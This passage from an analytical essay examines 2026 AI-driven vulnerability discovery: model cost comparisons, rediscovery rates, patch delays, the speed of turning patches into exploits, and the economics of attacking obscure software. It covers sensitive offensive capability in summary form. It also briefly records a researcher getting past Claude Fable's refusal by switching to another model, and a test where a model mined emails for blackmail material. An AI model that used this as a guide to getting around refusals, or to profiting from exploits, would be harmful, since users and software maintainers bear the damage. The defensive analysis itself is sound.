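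AISLE then ran the scanner on FreeBSD's entire kernel, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines, using GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's cheapest model. Hundreds of reports passed the scanner's own review. AISLE examined the 30 to 40 highest-confidence reports with help from coding assistants, and some described real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one bug and agreed to fix it. FreeBSD's security team was still investigating another, a memory error about 26 years old, when Fort wrote. This scan, a similar one of OpenBSD and all the tests cost under $100 in total.

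This is much better evidence than the first test, because nobody had told the model where the new bugs were. It still doesn't show that GPT-5.4-nano would have found Anthropic's flaw. The model would have had to report the flaw, as it did in two of three runs, and the scanner would have had to rank that report among the top 30 to 40 out of hundreds. The price also leaves out the cost of checking the reports. At the rates that Pesoli and colleagues assumed, having an expert spend 30 to 60 minutes on each of those 30 to 40 reports would cost $1,500 to $10,000, though the coding assistants probably saved some of that time.

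Fort also reports that the cheap scanner reliably detected only a handful of the OpenSSL flaws that AISLE's full system had found, and there were others that none of the six models detected. He expected it to miss many of AISLE's more complex logic flaws. Cheap models can apparently find some old kernel bugs that everyone had overlooked, but AISLE needed a more elaborate system for the rest.

### Public models in a better scaffold

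Xint, the company that later found four of the five nginx flaws, thought the early tests with open-weight models did not reflect real-world conditions. Xint's *The Frontier Isn't the Model* claims that publicly available models could already find the flaws Anthropic showcased when used with a good scaffold to manage the search. Xint also says it found 12 high-severity bugs that weren't in Anthropic's announcement. Its summary gives no success rate or count of false reports, so it's hard to tell whether the method is dependable or Xint had a few lucky runs.

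Xint sells the scaffold, which gives it a reason to play down the model. But Leano (2026) says that Xint's system, besides re-finding flaws that Anthropic had already described, found several high-severity zero-days in August 2025, with no human help and in a single pass through millions of lines of code. AISLE had a similar record, with more than 180 CVEs in over 30 projects by April. It used models from several companies, and Fort says that Anthropic's weren't consistently the best for the work.

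*Finding zero days with any model* (2026), on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, appears to describe the same project as Niels Provos's account of rediscovering his own OpenBSD bug. The researcher used an open-source scaffold with Opus 4.6, the smaller Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight GLM 5.1. The scaffold rediscovered known flaws and found new zero-days in widely used software.

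New discoveries like these are the best support for the continuity view, because hindsight can't have helped. They show that models older or cheaper than Mythos Preview could find serious zero-days, but not that those models would have found the same zero-days as Mythos Preview, or as many for the same money.

### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison would give every model the same unpatched code and the same amount of money, and check all findings the same way. It would count the confirmed flaws, the false reports and the hours people spent on them.

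The models should be compared on the same budget in dollars because their prices differ so much. Opus 4.6 costs a fifth as much per token as Mythos Preview, so the $20,000 that paid for a thousand Mythos Preview runs on OpenBSD would buy about 5,000 Opus 4.6 runs of the same length. Opus 4.6 would be equally good value if each run had a fifth of Mythos Preview's chance of finding a hard flaw. GPT-OSS-120B costs about 1/600 as much as Mythos Preview, so it would need only about 1/600 of the chance per run.

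Including the cost of checking reports could reverse that result. The same $20,000 would buy about 600,000 runs of GPT-OSS-120B. If just 1% of them ended in a false report, someone would have to check 6,000 reports. At $50 each, that would cost $300,000, fifteen times the cost of the runs. A more expensive model that produces fewer false reports could easily be cheaper overall.

Each published comparison has a limitation. Anthropic gave every model the same code, with about 7,000 entry points, and graded crashes automatically, but it allowed only one run each. With equal spending, a model at Opus 4.6's price would have had about five runs. Wu and colleagues recorded the cost of having several models judge the same places in Pillow, but nobody confirmed the findings. AISLE used the same file and the same checks for six models but didn't include Mythos Preview.

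Anthropic could run the comparison most easily because it has the unpatched code, the older models and a list of the flaws that Mythos Preview found. But it would have to pay for thousands of runs, and the results might make its new model look less exceptional.

### One accepted flaw in curl

Several other AI scanners had examined curl's code before Mythos Preview searched it. Stenberg's security team accepted only one of Mythos Preview's first five reports and rated that flaw low-severity. Epoch AI counts the other four as false positives. In *Mythos Finds a Curl Vulnerability* (2026), Stenberg called Anthropic's announcement "an amazingly successful marketing stunt".

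There were probably still plenty of flaws in curl when Mythos Preview first scanned it. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reported at the end of June that curl had recently disclosed 18 vulnerabilities, six of which AISLE had found. The curl team also accepted six low-severity flaws from Anthropic's later batch of reports. Epoch AI took the result of the first scan as a sign that earlier AI tools had already found everything in curl that Mythos Preview could have, but these later discoveries make that unlikely.

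We can't learn much about a model from one scan of a well-searched program anyway. In the earlier example of a program with ten flaws, 64 runs found 6.3 of them on average, leaving 3.7. Another 64 runs with the same model would find about 0.9 more, and a model ten times as likely to find each flaw would find about 2.9 more. Finding just one flaw is therefore what we would expect from a model no better than the last. It is somewhat fewer than we would expect from a much better model, but such a model could easily find only one.

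The extra findings also become less important. Stenberg reports that 41 of 45 findings (about 91%) in a later AI batch identified real problems, but he described their severity as trivial, and many were theoretical problems that no user had ever run into. Eleven were still waiting for a fix when he wrote, and he was reconsidering whether curl should keep taking part.

curl also offers some evidence about timing. The project had closed its bug bounty after a flood of worthless AI reports. According to Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, these gave way to what he calls "high quality chaos", starting perhaps in March 2026. That was a month before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the people sending those first good reports were presumably using other models.

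### The price of one V8 flaw

Another way to check for continuity is to test different models on the same flaw. Xint tested seven generally available models on one critical flaw in Chrome's V8 engine. Xint says the flaw wasn't in the models' training data.

| When | Result | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Not found | $350 | 25 hours |
| July 2026 | Found | $43 | – |
| September 2026 | Found | $4.24 | 13 minutes |

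Xint is inconsistent about the first date, giving it as May in one place and as eight months before the latest result in another. This doesn't affect the tenfold fall in price from July to September. Prices can't keep falling that fast for long, since another year at that rate would bring the price down to a few millionths of a dollar.

Cheaper tokens don't seem to explain the fall in cost. The failed search cost $14 an hour, and the successful one in September cost about $20 an hour. The later search cost less overall because it took only 13 minutes, which suggests that the model reached the right part of the code much sooner.

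The test has a big advantage over counting vulnerabilities. A count can rise just because people spend more or search easier code, but neither can explain a change in the cost of finding one particular vulnerability.

A single flaw can't show how fast prices are falling in general. An easy flaw that already cost $4 to find in May had little room to get cheaper, and a harder one might still be impossible to find at a reasonable price. Prices will fall most for flaws that were just too hard for the previous model. If Xint's prices come from single successful runs, like the $25 for the WordPress flaw, part of the drop from $43 could also be chance.

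The result also seems to conflict with Xint's argument in April that the model matters less than the scaffold. The best generally available model in May failed after 25 hours, while a newer one succeeded in 13 minutes. Both can be true if the V8 test used little scaffolding, which would fit Xint's aim of showing what an ordinary attacker could do with "an off-the-shelf model and a credit card". A specialist with a good scaffold might have found the flaw in May. Xint benefits from both conclusions, since falling attack costs are also a reason to buy scanning.

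AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers more tasks, although they are prepared security tasks instead of zero-days. It compares costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, cost $0.28, about 98% less. For Opus 4.6 and the open-weight GLM-5.2, released four months apart, the costs were $15.17 and $6.12, a 60% drop. The price of the same work is falling quickly, but the rate depends heavily on which models one compares.

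### How far open-weight models trail

Once an open-weight model has an ability, anyone who runs the model can use it. In October the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, trailed the leading models by six to seven months on cyber tasks, according to Barry. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a shorter average lag of four months for general ability in May.

AISI's July estimate of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, is based on two kinds of test. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the simulated company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI put less weight on the second result because it had fewer networks than short tasks and couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

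GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities came close enough to Mythos Preview's to worry Anthropic. About five months after Mythos Preview was announced, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities to build complete exploits autonomously. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, but Epoch AI's own evidence also suggests the model is capable. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes into working exploits before the fixes reached users. Each exploit cost roughly $1,000, about half the cost of each exploit Opus 4.6 had built against a weakened Firefox.

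None of this shows that a cheap model could have matched Mythos Preview in April. Epoch AI's index also mostly measures exploit-building, so the lag in finding flaws could well be different. AISLE's tests suggest there may have been hardly any lag for simple flaws like the one in FreeBSD. But only one of the eight models it tested fully explained the OpenBSD flaw, even when given the relevant code.

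The lag has stayed about the same since the summer, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot AI released in November, performed about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5, from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than AISI's earlier ones. Neither model completed the hardest network.

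## Does finding more vulnerabilities use up the supply?

Fixing a vulnerability takes one flaw away from attackers, and how much that helps depends on how many are left. Aggarwal and Singh write that fixing one flaw out of six is a real improvement, but nobody would notice one fewer out of 6,000. They argue that people in security used to act as though flaws were scarce only because their tools found them slowly.

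If flaws are scarce, the surge of 2026 could be a one-off that clears a backlog and leaves attackers little to find, but if they are plentiful, it could go on for years without making software much safer. Researchers have disagreed since the mid-2000s about which is true.

### Rescorla's case against looking

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, started from the harm that disclosure does by exposing unpatched machines to attack. Call that damage C_pub. If the finder keeps quiet instead, there is a probability p_r that an attacker discovers the same flaw and uses it in secret, which adds damage C_priv before the flaw becomes public anyway. Disclosure therefore reduces the expected damage only if

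p_r × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If secret attacks do a quarter as much damage as public ones, p_r has to be above 80%.

Rescorla thought p_r was far lower. If searchers were likely to find any given flaw, fixing flaws should shrink the supply, and people should find fewer in an old release each year. He looked for this decline in a US government index of vulnerabilities and found no significant trend in four operating system releases, including Windows NT 4.0 and FreeBSD 4.0. Even when he combined 1,391 flaws in a way that exaggerated the decline, the supply took years to halve. He gives the half-life as 2.5 years in one place and about 3.5 in another, while his fitted exponential curve implies about 2.8.

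The main difficulty, which Rescorla acknowledged, is that nobody had recorded how much effort went into searching. A steady rate of discovery could mean that the supply of vulnerabilities was barely shrinking, or that it had shrunk but more people were searching.

### Two decades of OpenBSD

Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* used better data. It traced flaws through OpenBSD's code history to identify those already in version 2.3, released in May 1998. People reported 58 of these in the first half of the seven-and-a-half-year study and 28 in the second. A statistical model fitted to the reports suggested that people had found 67.6% of the original flaws, leaving about 40. The decline was slow, though, with half of the reported flaws taking at least 2.6 years to be found.

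Estimates of what remains can be badly wrong. Ozment's earlier paper, *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, fitted two models to thirty months of reports on version 2.2 and estimated that about 4 or 11 flaws remained, depending on the model. The later study lists 60 more flaws from version 2.3 that people found after those thirty months. The two studies didn't cover exactly the same code or use the same sources, but Ozment himself replaced the early estimate with the later, slower one.

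The 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found was in OpenBSD for nearly all of the period the later study covered, and nobody reported it. A model fitted to past reports can only estimate how many flaws the same sort of search would eventually find, so it leaves out any that need a different sort.

*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou and colleagues) extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years, added nine years of Firefox data, and found that both became safer. But *The Tip of the Iceberg* (Alexopoulos, Habib and colleagues, 2020) found no clear evidence of a falling rate in the much larger collection of software in Debian, a version of Linux. Fixing flaws can evidently deplete the supply in a well-maintained project, but this doesn't seem to happen everywhere.

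### When two searchers find the same flaw

Fixing a flaw that an attacker would have found can also help, even if it doesn't noticeably shrink the pool. The chance that two searchers independently find the same flaw, called rediscovery, is therefore as important as the total number of flaws.

Ozment used Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 to measure how often people independently find the same flaw. Of 182 flaws that Microsoft credited to someone, at least 14 (7.7%) had two or three independent finders. This is probably an underestimate, because it covers only the time Microsoft spent preparing each patch. Once a patch is out, a second finder has little reason to report the flaw.

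Two studies from 2017 gave quite different estimates of how often different people find the same flaw. RAND, a research institute, studied a private stockpile of exploits and found that outsiders discovered about 5.7% of the underlying flaws each year. In *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery*, Schneier (2017) presented a study with Trey Herr and Christopher Morris that put the yearly rate at 15% to 20%. At a constant 5.7%, outsiders would take about 12 years to find half of the flaws in a stockpile, compared with about three years at 20%. Herr told CyberScoop that a rate as high as his study's meant governments should keep fewer flaws secret for their own use.

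The gap may be partly real. According to Flashpoint, a security company that criticised RAND's data, RAND suggested that people who look for flaws to exploit may look for different ones from people who report them. Two people who search in similar ways will find the same flaw more often.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and a defender and an attacker each find ten on average. If every flaw is equally easy to find, both will find about one of the same flaws. Now suppose each searcher has a 70% chance of finding each of ten "favourite" flaws and a 1-in-30 chance of finding each of the other 90. They still find ten each on average, but the overlap depends on whether they have the same favourites.

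| Searchers' strengths | Flaws both find | Left for the attacker after the defender's fixes |
|---|---|---|
| All flaws equally easy | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| Same ten favourites | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Different favourites | 0.6 | 9.4 |

In all three cases the defender removes a tenth of the flaws. That tenth includes half of the flaws the attacker would have found if the two use similar models, but few of them if their models have different strengths.

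Frequent collisions also don't prove that flaws are running out. A common way to estimate a population from two samples is to multiply their sizes and divide by the overlap. In the second row, this gives 10 × 10 ÷ 5 = 20 flaws, although the program has 100.

### Similar models, similar finds

Tests on known flaws show that AI models tend to find and miss the same ones. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) tested eight agents on code changes that introduced known flaws. The best agents each found about three quarters of the flaws. If their misses were independent, three such agents would together find about 98%, but the top three together found only about 90%. The four weakest agents found only one flaw that the top four had all missed.

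Simecek and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested ten cheap models on 95 flaws. All ten models found the same 21 flaws and missed the same 11. If the models found flaws independently, each would need to find about 86% of them for all ten to find the same 21, and there would then be almost no chance that all ten missed the same flaw. Nine of the 11 missed flaws were in C code, which suggests that large C programs are hard for all of these models.

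In the code-review test, GPT-6 Sol found 58 flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, and missed only four that the older model had found. A defender using the newer model would have left very little for an attacker using the older one to find. But both models come from the same company, and the findings of models from different companies may overlap less. In Unit 42's comparison, most of the leading model's findings were unique to it.

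In 2026, maintainers began to notice different people reporting the same bugs. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, a long-time Linux developer, as saying that the kernel's security list used to get two or three reports a week and now gets five to ten a day, most of them correct. Tarreau said that duplicates had never happened before and now arrive daily. Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at Red Hat, reported that independent groups using language models were finding the same flaws during embargoes, the periods when finders keep quiet so that developers can prepare a patch. By May, Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, was complaining of "enormous duplication" from people using the same tools (Slashdot, *Linus Torvalds*). Tom's Hardware quotes him as calling bugs detected by AI "pretty much by definition not secret".

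Some of this duplication comes from volume alone. If about twenty times as many reports arrive each week, each has about twenty times as many others it could match. There is also some disagreement about how common duplicates are. One participant in the mailing-list discussion *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) had sent about a dozen reports to a major project without anyone calling any of them a duplicate. A dozen reports are too few to settle the matter, because even if one report in five were a duplicate, twelve in a row would be new about 7% of the time.

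The 23% share of duplicates in Anthropic's public ledger is well above Ozment's 7.7%, but some of those duplicates may be bugs that Claude itself found more than once. Better evidence that rediscovery has increased is that experienced maintainers see it daily, and that five teams found the same critical nginx flaws at about the same time.

If rediscovery has increased, secret flaws should stay secret for less time. d'Antoine (2026) makes this argument in *Introducing the Half-Day*, written for Margin Research, a New York security firm. A "half-day" is a flaw that the manufacturer still doesn't know about, but that a buyer should expect to become public soon because AI models search the software so heavily. More rediscovery also raises the risk that buyers, who usually can't inspect an exploit before paying, will buy a duplicate of one they already own. The argument is plausible, but d'Antoine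 supports it with rising CVE counts instead of measured lifespans. Repeating RAND's study on a stockpile from 2026 would test it directly.

### Outspending the other side

Böhme and Falk consider how much an attacker can still find by fuzzing a program that defenders have already fuzzed. In their example, Google uses 100 times as many machines, 2.5 million in all, to find and fix five more critical bugs. They write that an attacker with 5 million machines would then have at most about a 15% chance of finding another.

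The 15% doesn't follow from Böhme and Falk's law that each doubling of machines adds about the same number of flaws. Going from one machine to 100 takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 doublings, so five bugs amount to about 0.75 per doubling. If the finds are independent, the chance that one doubling finds at least one bug is 1 − e^(−0.75), or about 53%. Böhme and Falk don't derive the 15%, but it equals log 2 ÷ log 100, the share of the five bugs that one doubling should find.

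Even that is slightly too low, because the attacker's search comes on top of Google's. The bugs that remain have survived 2.5 million machines, and the attacker tries fresh random inputs on 5 million more. The attacker should therefore find whatever a search with 7.5 million machines would have found beyond Google's. If A is the attacker's budget and D the defender's, the expected number of finds is

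0.75 × log₂(1 + A/D)

| Attacker's budget compared with defender's | Expected finds | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.10 | 10% |
| Equal | 0.75 | 53% |
| Twice | 1.2 | 70% |
| Ten times | 2.6 | 93% |
| A hundred times | 5.0 | 99% |

Under this law, defenders can protect themselves without finding every flaw. If they search ten times as much as the attacker, the attacker has about a 10% chance of finding anything.

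Defenders gain less from outspending attackers if searching keeps turning up new flaws. Lohn and Jackson studied bug-bounty crowds whose total finds grow roughly as effort to the power 0.6. At that rate, if both sides start with equal budgets and the defender then spends ten times as much, the attacker still finds about 45% as many flaws as before (11^0.6 − 10^0.6, compared with 2^0.6 − 1). Under Böhme and Falk's law, it would be about 14%. Lohn and Jackson warned that more creative ways of finding vulnerabilities could backfire by producing a continual flood of flaws for defenders to manage.

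Attackers can also concentrate their spending. If a defender spreads a budget evenly over 100 similar programs, an attacker with the same budget can spend it all on one, as in the last row of the table. The calculation assumes that both sides search in the same way and that the defender fixes everything it finds. An attacker whose model has different strengths would do better than calculated here.

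### What exploit prices show

Exploit prices should rise if flaws are running out and fall if flaws have become easy to find. In *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, AISLE's Ondrej Vlcek reports that the highest price brokers pay rose from $1.5 million in 2016 to $2.5 million in 2019 and is now $7 million to $9 million, but names no source for these figures. Vlcek concludes that discovery isn't becoming a commodity. AISLE sells discovery, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

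Most of the rise in exploit prices came before the AI findings of 2026. In 2024, Crowdfense was already offering up to $7 million for an attack on the iPhone. The highest price grew by about 23% a year from 2019 to 2024 and by about 13% a year from 2024 to 2026. These are advertised prices and may come from different brokers, so the apparent slowdown isn't reliable, but there is no sign that AI made prices rise faster.

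The top price is also a poor measure of how hard flaws are to find, because buyers pay it for a complete attack on a well-defended phone. Better defences or richer buyers could raise that price even if each flaw became cheaper to find.

Ordinary flaws seem to be losing value. Vlcek agrees that a flaw anyone can find with a generic prompt is worth almost nothing, because its finder can't expect to be the only one who knows about it. Forescout, another security company, reports that HackerOne paused bug bounties and cited the spread of AI-assisted discovery. The pause doesn't necessarily mean that flaws are worthless to attackers, since a large number of reports also makes a bounty programme expensive to run.

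These prices are consistent with some flaws being much harder to find than others. AI has made the easy ones cheap to find, but attacks on the best-defended products remain scarce.

### New code, new flaws

So far, there is little sign that maintainers are getting fewer good reports, as they should be if repeated AI searches were exhausting the supply. Linux reports were still increasing in the spring, and curl kept receiving valid reports after several scans, though mostly of minor problems. AISLE announced 21 more issues in FFmpeg in early August 2026, after years of fuzzing and then Anthropic's $10,000 search. Three weeks later it announced six high or critical flaws, one of them 19 years old, although the two announcements may overlap.

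Developers also keep adding flaws. In Ozment and Schechter's study, 53 of the 140 flaws reported in OpenBSD had entered the code after version 2.3. Shi and colleagues found that newer code in OpenBSD and Firefox wasn't necessarily more secure than older code, even though both projects became safer overall.

AI now writes some of the new code, and *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) found that agents working in a project with insecure code can copy its flaws into what they add. Fixing an old flaw may therefore also prevent new copies of it. The agents often recognised these flaws when asked to review their work.

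Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) gave three models identical requests for small automation tools. The programs had largely the same vulnerabilities, and only three flaws were unique to one model. Any defender or attacker who learns one of these patterns can search for it in a lot of code. Neither study measured how many flaws AI-written code has added to widely used software.

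The supply depends on how fast developers add flaws and how fast people remove them. Suppose developers add 20 flaws a year to a program, and searchers find and fix 10% of its flaws each year. The total settles at 200, where 20 flaws are added and 20 removed each year. If better tools double the removal rate to 20%, reports jump to 40 a year, then fall back to 20 as the total halves to 100. If AI-written code then doubled the number of new flaws to 40 a year, the total would grow back to 200.

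If reports fell and stayed lower while people searched just as hard, that would be good evidence that the backlog was shrinking. Microsoft's monthly total was still far higher in September than in July.

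## What should defenders do if finding vulnerabilities keeps getting cheaper?

Finding a vulnerability protects people only after someone has checked the report and written, released and installed a fix on the machines that run the software. AI has made finding much cheaper, but the later steps have hardly sped up. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) examined a decade of public records, including more than 300,000 CVEs and the timelines of about 1,400 disclosures. Disclosures more than doubled in 2026, but the time developers took to fix a flaw and the time attackers took to use one did not noticeably change.

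### Twenty-one reports a day, three patches

In Anthropic's campaign, findings pile up at both review and patching. Between 26 August and 2 November, the outside firms that check its findings reviewed about 20 a day. At that rate, they would need more than four years to review the remaining 31,590 candidates. Between 22 May and 2 November, maintainers received about 21 reports a day from Anthropic and patched about three.

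Anthropic calls human triage the "rate limiting step" on its dashboard, which Coopersmith quoted in May. By November, the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers after that check. Some of the other 4,147 are duplicates, and others are still waiting for Anthropic to report them. Anthropic sent another 3,225 reports straight to maintainers with no outside check, sometimes at the maintainers' request. (KIberblick had put that number at nearly 5,000.) Skipping the outside check shortens Anthropic's queue but leaves maintainers with more checking to do.

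Nick Craig-Wood maintains rclone, a program for copying files to and from cloud storage. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that the project received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in one month of summer 2026. About three quarters contained something that needed attention. GitHub used to take two or three days to assign a CVE number and now takes three to four weeks, so rclone releases fixes without one. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* attributes the closure of reward programmes at curl and HackerOne to backlogs like these.

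Pesoli and colleagues argue that whoever runs the search should also pay to confirm each flaw and prepare a fix before contacting the maintainer. They would judge a campaign by accepted fixes per hour of maintainers' time. Suppose one report in five is real, checking a report takes an hour, and writing and releasing a fix takes three. A maintainer who gets unconfirmed reports then spends eight hours on each fix. If a confirmed report with a tested patch takes only an hour to review and release, a volunteer with 16 free hours a month can release 16 fixes instead of two.

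AI can write some of those patches. Lbath and colleagues report that by October 2025 agents could find, confirm and patch real flaws without human help, but that patching is the least measured of these abilities. People get security fixes wrong too. In one study that Lbath and colleagues cite, about 7% of 4,080 fixes did not fully remove the flaw.

### Half the machines after 100 days

Even a perfect patch does nothing until people install it. Lohn and Jackson model the share of machines that have installed a patch t days after its release as

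share patched = 1 − e^(−t/144)

In the model, about one in 144 unpatched machines gets the patch each day. The figure of 144 is based on an earlier study, which found that for about half of all vulnerabilities, half of the machines had the patch within about 100 days. At that rate, 5% of machines have the patch after a week, 19% after a month and 50% after 100 days. After a year, 8% are still vulnerable.

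Newer data suggest that organisations patch the most urgent flaws faster. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes more than a billion records from Qualys, a vulnerability-management vendor, covering flaws that the US government lists as known to have been exploited. In 2025, 35% of affected installations were still open 28 days after the flaw was listed. That corresponds to replacing 144 in the formula with about 27.

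Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for organisations, is faster still. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of enrolled devices, which corresponds to a value of about 3 in the formula. Some of those devices restart and finish installing the patch only on day 11, so the last row of the table is slightly too favourable.

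| Patching rate | After 7 days | After 30 days | After 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lohn and Jackson (144) | 5% | 19% | 50% |
| Abbasi's 2025 data (27) | 23% | 67% | 98% |
| Windows Autopatch (3) | 90% | Almost all | Almost all |

The 98% is too high because the formula doesn't account for the roughly 9% of installations that Abbasi reports stay open with no prospect of a fix. The Qualys figures also cover only the flaws that administrators have the most reason to patch, and they measure time from the government listing instead of the patch's release. Ordinary flaws may still take about as long to patch as Lohn and Jackson assumed.

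Patching was already slowing before Mythos Preview. In 2024, only 27% of the installations were still open after 28 days. Organisations closed more of them in 2025 than in any earlier year, but the number they had to deal with rose by 78%. According to CyberScoop's account of Verizon's report, the share of listed flaws that organisations had fully fixed fell from 38% to 26%, and the median time for a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. That median presumably covers only the flaws that were fully fixed.

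Lohn and Jackson also tested which delay matters most. Installing patches five times faster greatly reduced the share of exploitable machines, while writing them instantly barely reduced it. The test covered only flaws disclosed before a patch existed, but even for those, half the patches are ready within about 10 days on their fitted curve. The finding that installation speed matters more may not hold for the roughly 4,460 reports from Anthropic that maintainers haven't patched, because users have no patch to install yet.

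### From patch to exploit in under an hour

Working out an attack from a patch used to take a specialist weeks. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 n-days took a month or more to exploit. Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic measured how much faster a model can turn a patch into an attack.

Mythos Preview received 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine, along with versions of the engine from before and after each fix. The model produced its first working proof, an input that crashed only the old version, in about 12 minutes. It produced proofs for 14 of the 18 flaws. It completed its first full exploit in just under an hour and had eight after about 12 hours. These exploits attacked the engine on its own, without the rest of the browser's defences.

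They then tested Mythos Preview on 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, for which it had no source code. It triggered 18 of them within six hours, for about $2,200 in total. For another $15,700, or about $2,000 each, it built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and the model triggered 13 of those. Administrators may need to stop using such ratings to decide which flaws can wait.

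An attacker still has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, so a real campaign would take longer. The best public Anthropic model at the time, Opus 4.8, built two exploits for Firefox and none for Windows. But the ability has since spread to an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, which Epoch AI used to build Firefox exploits from patches for about $1,000 each.

The patching formula shows who loses most from faster exploits. The next table gives the average number of days a machine stays unpatched while a working exploit exists.

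| Patching rate | Exploit takes 30 days | Exploit is immediate |
|---|---|---|
| Lohn and Jackson (144) | 117 days | 144 days |
| Abbasi's 2025 data (27) | 9 days | 27 days |
| Windows Autopatch (3) | Almost none | 3 days |

Immediate exploits add only about a quarter to the exposure of slow organisations, which were exposed anyway. Exposure triples for an organisation that patches at the 27-day rate, because it used to finish much of its patching before an exploit existed. The fastest organisations are still much safer than the rest, but they can no longer expect to finish patching before attackers have an exploit.

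This hasn't yet shown up in public records of attacks. Attackers may not have adopted the method widely, or the records may lag behind the attacks.

### When a rumour is enough

Keeping a reported flaw secret until its patch is ready works only if outsiders can't find the flaw before then. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, found in August 2026 that this secrecy can fail very quickly.

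Madhavapeddy shared a fix for public discussion, expecting to have a week or two before release. Willison reports that within about ten minutes, Madhavapeddy's website was receiving requests that tried to use the flaw. OSV's *Path traversal in Cohttp.Path.resolve_local_file* (2026), an entry in a public database, appears to describe the same flaw. The software had not fully decoded a requested file path when it checked for attempts to leave the permitted folder, so an encoded attempt could get through. Someone reported the flaw on 11 August, and the proposed fix became public three days later.

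The timing is suggestive, but scanners send requests like these to websites all the time, so some may have arrived by chance. Madhavapeddy's own experiment is stronger evidence. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes him as saying that his agents could find the flaw "just by knowing roughly what it was about". Claude Fable refused the task, so he switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro. The refusal would have delayed an attacker no longer than it delayed him, a defender.

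Whether embargoes should be shorter depends on how often other people find the same flaw. RAND measured a rate of 5.7% a year in 2017, which implies only about a 1.4% chance that someone else will find a given flaw during a 90-day embargo. If AI had raised the rate to 50% a month, the chance would be about 88% over 90 days and 15% over a week. Nobody has measured the current rate, though maintainers say they receive far more duplicate reports than they used to.

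A shorter embargo doesn't make maintainers work faster. If it ends before a patch is ready, publication gives attackers the details while users have no patch to install. Shortening all embargoes makes sense only if independent rediscovery has become common and maintainers get help with the fixes.

The delay between a visible fix and its release is much harder to justify. The Firefox patches that Xiao and colleagues tested were public in the source code for a median of 19 days before users received them. Mozilla has since switched to releasing its small updates roughly weekly instead of monthly. Projects can also develop fixes in private and publish them only with the finished release. Either change is worth making even if AI improves no further, because existing models can turn a fix into an exploit within hours.

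### When 80 users are enough

Obscure software has long had some protection from being unprofitable to attack. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, put the attacker's calculation in one line:

value of attack = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding and exploiting the flaw

Attacking a program with 10,000 users costs less than attacking one with 10 million, but not a thousand times less, so criminals prefer the bigger one. Carlini and colleagues estimate that if the upfront cost is $1,000, an attacker needs at least several thousand users to expect any profit. If "several thousand" means 4,000, the attacker expects to earn about 25 cents per user, so the attack breaks even when the number of users equals the upfront cost divided by 25 cents.

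| Cost of a usable flaw | Users needed to break even |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | 4,000 |
| $90 | 360 |
| $20 | 80 |

The $90 figure comes from their test on 200 Chrome extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged 54 possible flaws for $270. The researchers checked them by hand and confirmed 19, three of them high-severity, so the model cost $90 per high-severity flaw. They judged that attacks like this weren't yet profitable.

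The cost of checking supports that judgement. Checking all 54 reports, at half an hour each and $100 an hour, would cost $2,700 and bring the total to about $990 per serious flaw. An extension would then need nearly 4,000 users to be worth attacking, more than any of these had. Agents can now do much of that checking by running the attack themselves. If the cost per flaw falls back to $90, an extension with 400 users becomes worth attacking. At $20, the average model cost per critical WordPress plugin flaw in 2026, 80 users are enough.

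Attackers can also tolerate more false positives than defenders. If 10% of their attempted exploits fail because the model flagged a flaw that doesn't exist, they lose about 10% of the value, while a defender who reports nonexistent flaws wastes a maintainer's time.

The 25-cent figure is a guess, and the formula leaves out the cost of reaching victims and collecting money from them. AI could also raise the profit per victim. In another test, a model read emails from the bankrupt company Enron and found an employee's affair, which a criminal could use for blackmail. Searching the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars in 2025, but models have become much cheaper since.

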